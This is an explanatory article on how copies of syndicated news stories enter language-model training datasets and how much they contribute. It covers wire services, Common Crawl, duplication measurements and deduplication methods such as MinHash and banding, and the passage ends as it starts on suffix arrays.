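# Duplicated news articles in web training data for language models

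## How do copies of one news story get into a training dataset?

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that its predictions better match a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, and a training run usually goes through it only once or a few times.

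The same news article often appears on many websites, because news agencies sell stories to many outlets and newspaper chains share articles among their own titles. A crawler, the program that downloads web pages for an archive, collects each of these pages separately. Unless someone removes the extra copies, a model can train on the same article dozens of times in a single pass over the dataset. This repetition can affect what the model recites and how much different outlets and claims influence it, so the people who build training datasets put a good deal of work into deduplication, the removal of repeated text.

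### From the reporter to the websites

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency that American newspapers and broadcasters own as a cooperative. It publishes about 1,100 stories a day, according to Straight Arrow News' *Print fades at the AP as buyouts and AI reshape the future*. These stories go to members, international subscribers and commercial customers, according to a notice on the site of the public-radio station WLRN (2019).

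A news agency such as the Associated Press (AP) edits a reporter's story and sends it to its clients, and each client can change it before publishing. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in American newspapers of the twentieth century. Staff at the agency edited a story on arrival, one of around 100 local AP bureaus could edit it again, and the newspaper then cut it to fit the page and wrote its own headline. Some stories were first written by a member newspaper, and AP passed them on to the others.

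News sites edit wire stories in much the same way online. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) imitated a client paper's version of a wire story by removing the dateline (the place name at the start), the agency credit and the first line, then cutting the last 30% of the text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives a real and more typical example, with a smaller edit, from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of about 30 million sentences from news sites that researchers use to test language models. One entry opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and another opens "(AP) - New York officials say", but the rest of the text is identical. AP stories normally carry the dateline and credit side by side, so each site seems to have kept only one of them.

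Agency clients are only one group of republishers. Metales and colleagues sorted pairs of matching articles by the reason they matched, with categories from newsroom practice:

| Kind of dependence | What happened | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Two outlets printed the same agency story | A local paper and a broadcaster both run an AP report |
| Same owner | Titles of one media group shared the group's own article | A chain's papers run one reporter's piece |
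| Syndication | An outlet republished licensed material from a source other than an agency | A CNN affiliate runs a CNN story; a paper buys a column |
| Press release | Two outlets reproduced the same release or statement | Two sites print a company's announcement |
| Aggregator | A site republished another outlet's article | A portal carries a newspaper's story in full |

The categories overlap, since all the papers in one group may carry the same agency story. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs and disagreed on 16, including 7 that one labelled wire copy and the other same-owner sharing. Both labels mean that one newsroom did the reporting. If two reporters cover the same fire separately, their articles are not copies, however similar they look. Silcock and colleagues counted two articles as duplicates only if both came from one source article, and they treated a story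 and its later update with breaking news as different texts.

Which of these routes a story takes depends on contracts between news companies, and those contracts change. Straight Arrow News' *Media pays AP for news content, but Gannett, McClatchy cut ties* reported that Gannett, the owner of USA Today and more than 200 other outlets, stopped buying from AP, signed with Reuters for international news and said it would share more content among its own newsrooms. The newspaper company Lee Enterprises is also trying to leave its AP contract early, according to Pew Research Center's *AP offers buyouts amid changing content strategy*. These changes probably replace some copies of wire stories with copies shared among outlets that have the same owner, leaving the articles no less repetitive. Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*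 (2026) reports that practically every large technology company is an AP customer, but these companies may use the material in a chatbot and never publish it on a public page.

Scraper sites republish articles without permission. In 2023 the news-rating company NewsGuard identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rework articles from the New York Times, Reuters and CNN. The Star's *AI chatbots help web content farms copy work from top publishers* reported that their posts contained text, photos and quotes identical to the originals and gave no credit. It is hard to say how far the practice has spread since then. The Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of a random sample of web pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), but that figure covers all kinds of machine-written text, and the share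 that is reworked news is unknown.

### What the crawl adds

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2007 and gives the archive away. It releases each crawl as a separate snapshot. An investigation in The Atlantic found millions of articles from major news organizations in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The magazine named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that train on the archive.

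Common Crawl also runs a separate news crawl, CC-News, because the monthly schedule of its main crawl is poorly suited to developing events (Common Crawl, *News Crawl*). *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed all of CC-News from August 2016 to April 2026 and counted 1.357 billion articles from 133,565 web hosts. The crawler finds articles through feeds and sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of pages that publishers maintain. If the feed of a newspaper that subscribes to AP lists an AP story alongside the paper's own work, the crawler fetches both. *Infini-News* deliberately keeps duplicates, partly so that others can study how stories spread between outlets.

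A single publisher can also produce copies, for example when one page has several URLs. Links from newsletters and social networks often end in tracking codes, and a crawler can mistake each variant of the URL for a new page. *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) traced much of the duplication within Common Crawl's April 2014 snapshot to URLs that differed only in such codes, and noted far less of it in later snapshots. News sites also create other versions of a page, such as a stripped-down one for phones. Many keep both the print and online versions of an article, which *Deduplicating corpora* (2026) lists alongside syndication and agency copy as a cause of duplicates in newspaper collections.

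Copies also build up over time, because Common Crawl revisits pages it already holds and an old news article usually stays at the same URL. The snapshot in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) has 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion have URLs that no earlier crawl had visited. The other two thirds are repeat visits. In Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), repeat visits make up more than three quarters. Combining snapshots therefore adds copies of the same pages. *CCAligned* (2019) combined 68 snapshots with 169.4 billion documents and kept one document per URL, which left 29.6 billion, a cut of 83%.

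Those repeat visits seldom return exactly the same page. In Common Crawl's published statistics, the overlap in exact content between snapshots is about as small as the estimate's 1% error. The article may stay the same while the links and notices around it change. For example, Associated Press' *Gannett* (2025), an earnings report on the website of the Washington radio station WTOP, dates from July 2025 but ends with a 2026 copyright line. A program that looks for exact copies of whole pages would miss this kind of repeat.

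### From snapshot to dataset

Dataset builders usually clean raw snapshots before models are trained on them. Three of the resulting datasets appear often in research on duplication. Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a single snapshot of April 2019. RealNews contains 31 million articles from news sites in Common Crawl. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is much larger. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built it from 96 snapshots (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024), and it holds about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes.

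The FineWeb pipeline shows roughly what happens to the Mineola story after the crawl. The first step is text extraction, in which a program processes the web page's code and tries to keep the article while removing boilerplate, meaning the menus, notices and disclaimers that recur across a site. Two client papers' pages look quite different in a browser, but their extracted text is nearly the same, except for the editors' changes and any boilerplate the program missed.

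Filtering comes next. Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and removed pages with too much repetition within the page or other signs of poor text. About 36 trillion tokens remained. A competent news article generally passes such filters, and so do all its copies, because the filters check each page separately.

Only the deduplication step compares pages with one another. Penedo and colleagues grouped pages that shared most of their five-word sequences into clusters and kept one randomly chosen page from each. This left 20 trillion tokens, which further filters reduced to 15 trillion. Because they deduplicated each snapshot separately, copies of the same page from different snapshots remained. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million pages of state-run and public media from FineWeb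 and its multilingual sister dataset, and calculated that deduplication across the whole collection would leave 58 million.

Older datasets had cruder rules. RealNews dropped an article only if its first 100 characters matched those of an earlier article. That rule would keep both versions in the Mineola pair, because the dateline and the credit fall within those 100 characters.

Sampling is the last step. Developers rarely use all the data they have. They decide how much web text, code or reference material to put in the mixture and draw documents accordingly. They may also deliberately show the model some documents more than once, so a text can be repeated in training even when the dataset holds a single copy.

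### Templated pages

Some pages closely resemble each other because they were generated from the same template rather than copied. A publisher writes a text once with gaps for names, dates and numbers, and software fills them in. Sports results, weather forecasts, property listings and company earnings all suit templates.

The Gannett report on WTOP's site is an example. Automated Insights generated it from Zacks Investment Research data, and it gives Gannett's second-quarter net income as $78.4 million, or 42 cents a share, on revenue of $584.9 million. Gannett has since become USA TODAY Co., and Associated Press' *USA TODAY Co. Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) gives the next year's second-quarter net income as $9.1 million, or 6 cents a share, on revenue of $536.3 million. The two reports match word for word, including the weekday, except for the company's name, its stock symbol and four figures.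 Associated Press' *USA TODAY Co.: Q4 Earnings Snapshot* (2026), from the February between them, reports a loss instead of a profit and adds two sentences on the full year.

Reprints of the Mineola story repeat both its wording and its facts, so a dataset builder who deletes all but one loses almost nothing. The earnings reports repeat only their wording, so deleting one as a duplicate of the other removes a quarter's results, possibly from the entire dataset. How much that matters depends on the page. Lee and colleagues found that many of the near-duplicates in C4 looked computer-generated. Few developers would miss one of their examples, a flight advert with one version for Halifax to Basel and another for Maui to Dubrovnik, in which only the places, months and number of flights differ.

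News agencies also send their clients templated stories, such as company earnings reports. Many sites can publish copies of the same report, and reports for other quarters and companies have similar wording. A program that compares wording may therefore put them all in one cluster, even though they are different stories.

### Why the original is hard to identify

A dataset builder who has to keep one copy out of fifty might want the original, with its proper byline and publisher, but the original is hard to identify on the web. Editors often cut the agency credit, as in the first Mineola version, which makes the story look like the newspaper's own work.

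Publishers can name the preferred version of a page by putting a canonical link in its HTML, but this works poorly for news. *Automating, Operationalizing and Productizing Journalistic Article Analysis* (2017) reported that publishing systems often left the link out or filled it with whatever address the visitor had used, including tracking codes. Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* advises against canonical links for syndicated articles because the pages around them differ so much, and says that its search engine may in rare cases select a copycat site over the original. In 2010, Google tried a more direct method, two tags that let publishers name an article's original source, as described in Nieman Lab's *Google News experiments with metatags for publishers* (2010). Google now advises publishers to have their partners block it from indexing the copies. The tags it recommends for this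 address Google's crawlers by name, so they don't keep the copies out of Common Crawl.

Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said that Google works out which content is original "all the time" but that this gets harder when a publisher lets another prominent outlet run the article, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Details SEO Guidance For Content Syndication Partners* (2023).

Dates do not reliably show which copy is the original. A crawler records when it fetched a page, and it may well reach a client's copy before the original. Publication dates are better evidence where a program can extract them, but Metales and colleagues found that the earliest article in a duplicate cluster was often on a client's site that carried AP or Canadian Press material. The original may also be missing from the archive. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the monthly volume of CC-News fell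 from mid-2023, at about the time many news publishers told Common Crawl's crawler not to fetch their pages. If an outlet blocks the crawler and its syndication partners do not, only the partners' copies reach the archive.

The usual pipelines also discard much of the available evidence about who published first. *CORTEX* (2026) lists FineWeb, C4 and two other large web datasets as doing no metadata extraction, which would save details such as an article's author and date as separate fields. Dataset builders instead choose which copy to keep by rules unrelated to who published first. FineWeb's builders chose at random. *ContinuousBench* (2026), which cleaned one month of CC-News, kept the longer article of each matching pair, and *CCAligned* kept the longest version of each URL. Keeping the longer copy will tend to favor a client's page with an added local paragraph or leftover menu text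 over the news agency's own version.

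## How much of the news in web corpora is copied?

In the best sample available, about one English news article in five has a near-copy at another outlet, and the true share is probably higher. Other published figures for news articles range from 14% to 67%. They vary mainly because some researchers counted articles with a copy anywhere in the dataset, some counted only copies at other outlets, and some counted borrowed text of any kind.

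### Early figures from RealNews and C4

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured duplication in four datasets with two methods. They looked for near-duplicates, which are documents that match except for small edits, and for passages of at least 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) that appear word for word in more than one document.

| Dataset | Contents | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages |
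|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 30 million sentences from news sites | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| C4 | 365 million web pages of all kinds | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B | 2.9 million English Wikipedia pages | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Both methods found the most repetition in RealNews. Wikipedia had the fewest near-duplicates, and most of those the researchers saw were automatically generated pages, such as sports results. The One Billion Word Benchmark also comes from news sites, but 90% of its entries have fewer than 50 tokens, so the second method could find little repetition in it.

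Part of the gap between RealNews and C4 reflects how their builders had already removed some duplicates, rather than a difference between news and other web pages. C4's builders deleted repeated paragraphs wherever they occurred, while RealNews's builders used a weaker rule based mainly on an article's first 100 characters. For example, RealNews still contained two copies of a Reuters story about large motorcycles in Southeast Asia, one of which opens with a photo caption.

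In RealNews, 13.63% of articles match at least one other article. Deduplication removes fewer than that because it usually keeps one article from each cluster of matches. It cut RealNews by 8.9%, from 31.16 million articles to 28.39 million, so the average cluster probably had two or three articles.

The RealNews figure also includes both copying between outlets and copying within one publisher. Several of the sites with the highest rates of near-duplicates were alternative versions of a publisher's main site, such as New York magazine's mobile pages and a development version of the entertainment site Screen Rant. Lee and colleagues also noticed many aggregators. Among the larger sites, near-duplicates made up 92% of the 33,903 articles from gCaptain, which covers shipping, and 92% of the 73,403 from Product Reviews, but these two sites account for only about 2% of all the near-duplicates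 in RealNews.

### Copies between outlets in CC-News

In November 2026, Metales and colleagues measured copying between outlets directly. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles of more than 300 characters each from a CC-News collection covering 2017 to 2019. The articles came from 6,877 outlets. They compared the first 2,000 characters of articles from different outlets and linked two articles if they estimated that at least 60% of the five-word sequences found in either one appeared in both.

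The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 clusters, most of them pairs:

| Outlets in the cluster | Clusters | Share of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,550 | 61.7% |
| 3–5 | 3,858 | 31.5% |
| 6–10 | 670 | 5.5% |
| 11–50 | 165 | 1.3% |

The result depends little on the settings. A stricter threshold of 70% gives 17.4%, and a looser one of 50% gives 19.9%. Comparing full texts instead of openings gives 19.4%. This is unsurprising, since Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the median article in CC-News is only about 2,000 characters long. The share reaches 20.0% if the program also compares the last 2,000 characters of each article, which detects wire copy that a local paper has placed below its own introduction.

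To find out why articles matched, Metales and colleagues examined 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 of them, both outlets had printed the same agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 from syndication, 8 from press releases and 1 from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches between different stories whose pages shared boilerplate, such as a login form or a paywall notice.

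Agency stories make up only 42% of the 123 genuine matches, so removing every surplus copy of an AP or Reuters story would still leave most of the copying in place. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small (150 pairs) and an AI assistant drafted the labels from each article's title and opening. However, two researchers independently labelled 100 pairs and agreed every time on whether the two articles shared a source.

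Boilerplate doesn't seem to inflate the 18.9% share of linked articles much, even though 18% of the examined pairs were errors. The researchers deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles and ran the comparison again. The share remained 18.9%, and only 3 of the 119 labelled pairs that still matched were errors. However, the deletion also removed 7 genuine matches.

### Why the true share is probably higher

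The 200,000 articles are about 28% of the collection that Metales and colleagues drew them from, so many copies lie outside the sample. The program can link an article only if the sample includes at least one of its copies. If an article has one copy elsewhere in the collection, the chance of this is 28%. If it has three, each missing with probability 0.72, the chance is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. With ten copies, it is 96%.

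The program is therefore much more likely to detect copying in the sample when a story was widely printed than when it was reprinted once. If every copied article had three copies, the 18.9% would correspond to about 30% of the whole collection. If every one had ten, it would correspond to about 20%. We don't know how many copies each article actually has, and these calculations assume that the program finds every copy in the sample, but it misses reworded ones.

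The collection is a small part of CC-News. Its size is consistent with that of the CC-News dataset described in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which has 708,241 articles. According to Lazzaroni and colleagues, the CC-News crawler has collected an average of 11.6 million articles a month since 2016, so many of the copies it fetched are probably missing from the full collection as well as from the sample.

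The 18.9% also excludes repetition within a single outlet. The dataset's 708,241 articles all have different URLs, but *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that removing exact repeats from the same site leaves only 628,801, a cut of 11.2%. Some of these repeats aren't articles. For example, a notice inviting readers to register with the Indian news site Amar Ujala appears about 2,200 times.

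News collections in other languages have at least as much duplication. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset from a 15-year crawl of Armenian news sites and removed 22.4% of its 5.8 million articles as exact copies or near-duplicates. Deduplication also removed 19% of the articles scraped for *HunSum-1* (2023), a dataset of Hungarian news from Common Crawl, or about 363,000 of 1.88 million. Both shares are more than twice the 8.9% for RealNews, but the matching rules differed. Arakelyan and colleagues chose a low similarity threshold because news reprints often differ more than other web duplicates do. They also replaced every digit with a zero before comparing texts, so they probably treated some templated reports that differ only in their figures as duplicates.

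### The largest clusters are rarely news

General web datasets contain far larger clusters than the CC-News sample. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters of just two pages and 280 clusters of more than 5,000, the largest with 250,933 pages. The C4 sites with the most near-duplicates tended to be shops that used templates for many similar products.

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) described the eight largest clusters they found while building RefinedWeb, another dataset made from Common Crawl. Each had hundreds of thousands of pages, and none consisted of copies of a news story. The repeated text included a notice that a WordPress plug-in adds to sitemaps, a request to turn on JavaScript, a cookie notice, an offer of a domain name for sale, and a message to disabled customers in which only the phone numbers changed.

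In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) counted exact copies in ten datasets and found similar results. The most frequent text in OSCAR, a multilingual web dataset, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models, it was a template for records of plant names, which appeared about 214,000 times.

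A news story can't easily reach such numbers, because the number of outlets that could print it is limited. No cluster in the CC-News sample had more than 50 outlets. News copying consists mostly of small clusters, so someone who inspects only the biggest clusters in a dataset is likely to miss it.

The overall duplicate rate of a dataset is a poor guide to how much of its news is copied. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates, while C4 had none because its builders had already removed them. The deduplication method Penedo and colleagues used for RefinedWeb removed 7.6% of C4 but 61% of one version of OSCAR, because OSCAR's makers hadn't deduplicated that version before releasing it. News is also spread thinly across these datasets. Elazar and colleagues found that the New York Times has more pages in C4 than any other site, yet supplies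 less than 0.05% of the total.

### What journalism researchers have found

Journalism researchers were studying copied news well before anyone trained large language models on it. They tend to report higher rates of copying than language model researchers do, partly because they also count articles that borrow heavily from a news agency without closely matching its text.

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, compared 2,207 domestic news items from two weeks of British newspapers in 2006 with material from news agencies and other media. They chose four quality dailies and the mid-market Daily Mail to test the part of the press where people would least expect copying. About 30% of the items repeated agency or other media material almost word for word, and another 19% relied mainly on it, but the newspapers credited an agency for only 1%. *The Quality and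 Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, reports that 60% of the articles came wholly or mainly from ready-made sources when press releases and other public relations material were included.

One example is a front-page Daily Telegraph story about problems at the Wembley stadium site. It carried a reporter's byline, but most of its key facts and quotations were also in copy that the Press Association, the main British news agency, had sent out the day before. The rest matched reports in the Sun and the Evening Standard. A program that compares whole articles could easily miss the connection, because no single source supplied the whole text.

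The British figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the 18.9% from CC-News. If two newspapers cut and rearrange the same agency story differently, both articles rely on the agency, but they may no longer be near-duplicates. Conversely, a newspaper's own investigation counts as original reporting in the British study, but it would have a near-copy in CC-News if another title in the same group reprinted it.

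Research on French online news comes closer to the conditions of a web crawl. For *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything that French news media published online in 2013, grouped it by news event and traced who published first. They found that only 33% of the content was original and that a quarter of the stories appeared on another site in under four minutes. Copying is probably so common in their data partly because it covers nearly all the outlets that could copy from one another, whereas the CC-News sample is missing most of them.

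French readers saw less copying than these numbers imply. An earlier version of *The Production of Information in an Online World* estimated that original content made up 57.8% of what people read. A web crawler collects pages regardless of audience size, so copied text probably makes up a larger share of a crawl than of people's reading.

News is also copied across languages, and programs that match words cannot find these copies. *Rewrite the News* (2026) looked for the foreign stories that the Slovenian Press Agency had used in 1,037 of its articles. It compared each sentence with sentences from 237,551 articles by 15 foreign agencies, written in seven languages. None of the duplication rates for training datasets include translated copies.

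### What no one has measured

No one has measured how much of the news in a current, full-size training dataset is copied from other outlets. The CC-News sample ends in 2019, before many publishers blocked Common Crawl and before scraper sites could use chatbots to reword articles. Blocking may have removed more originals than copies, or the reverse, and rewording makes copies harder to detect, so a similar sample from 2026 could give a higher or lower figure.

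Duplication rates may also depend on which websites a corpus includes. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) gathered 103.9 million CC-News articles from 27,032 domains over six months, and found many pages that were not really news, such as Nike's product announcements. Only 17% of those domains also appeared in GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world. Two collections of world news can thus draw on mostly different sites, so a duplication rate measured in one may not hold for the other.

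The data for a better measurement already exist. Lazzaroni and colleagues built an index that can find any phrase in CC-News and suggested using it to measure how much of a country's press comes from news agencies, but they did not do so. In a dataset such as FineWeb, a researcher would first have to exclude copies from the crawler's repeat visits, which made up 73% of the English state-media articles that Li and colleagues extracted.

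## How do duplicate detectors work?

Most duplicate detectors compare only the wording of pages, without using information about who wrote a story or who printed it first. They also can't compare every page with every other. The 31 million articles in RealNews make about 485 trillion pairs, and a program that checked a million pairs a second would take 15 years. Dataset builders therefore use shortcuts, each of which misses certain kinds of copies.

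Suppose a news agency sends out a 404-word story and three newspapers print it. The first replaces the three-word dateline and changes nothing else. The second cuts the last 120 words, about 30% of the story. The third makes the same cut and adds 100 words of local reporting at the end. A reader would recognize all three as copies, but whether a duplicate detector does depends on its method and settings.

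### Exact copies

A hash function converts a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts get the same number, while texts that differ by even one character get unrelated numbers. A program can therefore find exact copies by hashing every page, sorting the results and keeping one page for each number. The same method works on URLs. The builders of C4 and RealNews dropped pages whose URL they already had. This removes repeat visits to the same address but not copies on other sites.

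Hashing usually comes first because it takes little compute to find exact copies this way. The Allen Institute for AI built the web data for its open Olmo 3 models from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and exact matching cut the filtered pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). That is far more repetition than Common Crawl's own statistics would lead one to expect, probably because the institute hashed the extracted text instead of the whole page. The company Reflection also hashed extracted text for its Beam model and cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

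None of the three newspapers' versions matches the agency's story exactly, so hashing whole texts keeps them all. Some dataset builders hash smaller pieces instead. OSCAR's builders removed repeated lines, and the builders of CC-100, another multilingual web dataset, removed repeated paragraphs. *LSHBloom* (2024) adapted the paragraph method to whole documents, treating a document as a duplicate when more than a set share of its paragraphs occur elsewhere. This could catch both shortened versions if the newspapers kept the agency's paragraph breaks.

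Even hashes take up a lot of memory when there are billions of them. A Bloom filter needs much less. It is a long row of bits, all set to 0 at the start. To add a text, the program applies several hash functions, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To check a text, the program looks up the bits that the same functions point to. If any bit is 0, the text is certainly new. If all are 1, the text is probably a repeat, although other texts may have set the same bits by chance. With 10 bits per text and seven hash functions, the chance of a false match is about 0.8%, and a filter for all of RealNews would take up 39 megabytes.

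RealNews was deduplicated with a Bloom filter, which dropped articles whose first 100 characters matched an earlier article's. This rule would keep the version with the new dateline but drop both shortened versions, because they open with the same text as the agency's. If the third paper had put its local reporting first, the rule would have kept that version too.

BFF is a tool that stores short word sequences in a Bloom filter and removes documents made up mostly of sequences already in the filter. A Bloom filter can't show which earlier text a new one matches. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that BFF defines duplicates differently from MinHash, the standard method for finding near-duplicates. BFF compares each document with the whole corpus, while MinHash compares documents with one another. An article assembled from several agency reports, like the Daily Telegraph's story about Wembley, might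 therefore count as a duplicate under BFF even if no single earlier article closely resembles it.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

To find near-duplicates, a program must measure how similar two texts are. It first breaks each text into shingles, which are runs of consecutive words or characters. With five-word shingles, the first covers words 1 to 5, the next covers words 2 to 6, and so on. The 404-word agency story has 400 shingles, assuming none occurs twice.

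The Jaccard similarity of two texts A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Replacing the three-word dateline changes only the first three shingles. The agency's story and the first paper's version therefore share 397 of their 403 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.985. Changing one word in the middle of the story lowers the similarity slightly more, because five shingles contain that word.

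Small edits affect character shingles less. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used runs of five characters to combine web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. In English, replacing one five-letter word changes about nine of the roughly 2,400 runs in a story of this length. But short character runs also recur in unrelated texts, which makes those texts look more alike than they are.

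### Why MinHash works

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash reduces each article to a short signature. The program applies a hash function to every shingle in the article and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with other hash functions. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in total for FineWeb, so each page's signature has 112 numbers, however long the page is.

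For any one hash function, the chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The hash function gives each distinct shingle across the two articles what is in effect a random number, so each is equally likely to have the smallest. The articles have the same minimum if that shingle occurs in both, and different minimums if it occurs in only one. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles, which is the definition of Jaccard similarity.

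The third paper's version has 380 shingles and shares 280 of them with the agency's story. Together, the two stories contain 500 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 280/500, or 0.56, and about 63 of the 112 numbers in their signatures should match. Estimating the similarity from the number of matches gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, which reduces the error to about half a point but makes the signatures 80 times longer.

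### Banding

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of comparisons. To avoid comparing most pairs, the program divides every signature into bands. FineWeb's signatures have 14 bands of eight numbers each. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band, and the program can find such pages by hashing each band and sorting the results, as it would for exact copies.

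The chance of a match follows from the similarity s. One number agrees with probability s, so a whole band of r numbers agrees with probability sʳ and fails to agree with probability 1 − sʳ. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Lee and colleagues give the same formula with the two letters exchanged. They used 450 bands of 20 numbers, and the resulting curve is much steeper than FineWeb's:

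| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb (b = 14, r = 8) | Chance of a match, Lee and colleagues (b = 450, r = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Penedo and colleagues describe FineWeb's settings as targeting pages with a similarity of at least 0.75, but the cutoff is gradual. A pair at exactly 0.75 has a 77% chance of matching, and a pair at 0.68 still has a 50% chance. Using more hashes can make the cutoff sharper but takes more computation. DataComp-LM aimed for a similarity of 0.8 and used a program to choose the bands that came closest to the desired match probabilities with a fixed number of hashes.

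Banding saves a great deal of time but misses some duplicates. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of signatures from 3 million Common Crawl pages, which took five days. A standard banding program from IBM took two hours and found 92% of the duplicates.

### Why a cut story can escape

FineWeb's settings give very different results for the three newspapers. In this table, containment is the share of the newspaper's shingles that also occur in the agency's story:

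| Newspaper's version | Shared shingles | Shingles in either text | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dateline | 397 | 403 | 0.985 | almost 100% | 99% |
| Last 30% cut | 280 | 400 | 0.70 | 56% | 100% |
| Same cut, plus local text | 280 | 500 | 0.56 | 13% | 74% |

The new dateline makes almost no difference, because the chance that all 14 bands fail to match is less than one in a trillion. The second paper added nothing of its own, but its version has a 44% chance of staying in the dataset alongside the agency's. The third paper's version will probably stay, even though it shares a 284-word passage, or 280 consecutive shingles, with the agency's story.

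Jaccard similarity is low in these cases because any text that appears in only one of the two articles lowers the score. That includes both the ending cut from the agency's story and the added local paragraphs. Containment measures how much of the newspaper's version also appears in the agency's story, so the missing ending doesn't lower it. It is 100% for the version that was only shortened and 74% for the version with local reporting.

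Reflection used containment for a different purpose, to keep test questions out of Beam's training data. The company removed any training document that contained at least 30% of a test sample's 13-word-piece sequences. It calculated the share from the test sample's sequences, not the document's, so that a short test text inside a long page would still count. The third paper's version contains about 69% of the agency story's 13-word sequences, so a similar rule would catch it. But such a rule could also remove a long news investigation because it reprints a short agency report in full.

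### A second check on each match

Two pages that agree in one band are only probably similar, so many programs check each candidate pair before removing anything. FineWeb's pipeline skips this check and treats any pair with eight matching numbers in a band as duplicates, including about one in 20 of the pairs that are only 50% similar.

The check that needs the least computation reuses the signatures. Alrashed and Orabona used the same 14 bands of eight numbers as FineWeb, but accepted a pair only if at least 80% of all 112 numbers agreed. Olmo 3 instead calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair within each group of candidates, which removes the error that comes from estimating similarity with signatures.

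Jaccard similarity barely depends on the order of a text, since two articles with the same paragraphs in a different order have nearly the same shingles. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, does depend on order. Lee and colleagues divided it by the length of the longer text, subtracted the result from 1, and counted a pair as duplicates only if both this score and the exact Jaccard similarity were above 0.8. Reflection also compared candidates by edit distance, but for some very repetitive groups and very long documents the calculation would have taken too long, so it removed the lower-ranked document without the full check.

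These checks prevent some wrong deletions, but they can't recover a copy that banding missed, and they reject some real copies. The second paper's version, at 0.70, would fail both the 80% rule and Lee and colleagues' rule even if the bands matched. If an editor moves the agency's last 60 words to the top, only a handful of shingles change, and the Jaccard similarity is still 0.98. But the edit score is only 0.70, because the program has to delete 60 words in one place and insert them in another. That copy would also stay in the dataset under Lee and colleagues' rule.

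### From pairs to clusters

Once the program has a list of matching pairs, it groups the pages into duplicate clusters. The usual approach puts two pages in the same cluster if they match directly or are linked by a chain of matches through other pages, then keeps one page from each cluster.

Indirect links are often useful for news. Suppose a fourth paper cuts the first 30% of the agency's story rather than the last. Its version and the second paper's share only 160 of 400 shingles, a similarity of 0.40, so they would match each other less than 1% of the time. But each has a similarity of 0.70 to the full story, and if both match it, all three end up in one cluster. A program may therefore recognize two shortened copies as the same story only if the crawl includes the full text.

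Clustering can join pages that have little to do with each other. If page A matches B because of a shared notice, and B matches C because of a shared article, A and C end up in the same cluster. Deduplication keeps only one page from the cluster, so a few bad matches can remove many unrelated pages. One safeguard, used in Olmo 3, is to compare every pair of pages in a group.

### Finding shared passages

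A suffix array finds repeated passages wherever they occur, regardless of how much other text the pages contain. The program joins all the documents into one long text, lists every suffix of that text (the stretch from a given position to the end), and sorts the list alphabetically.

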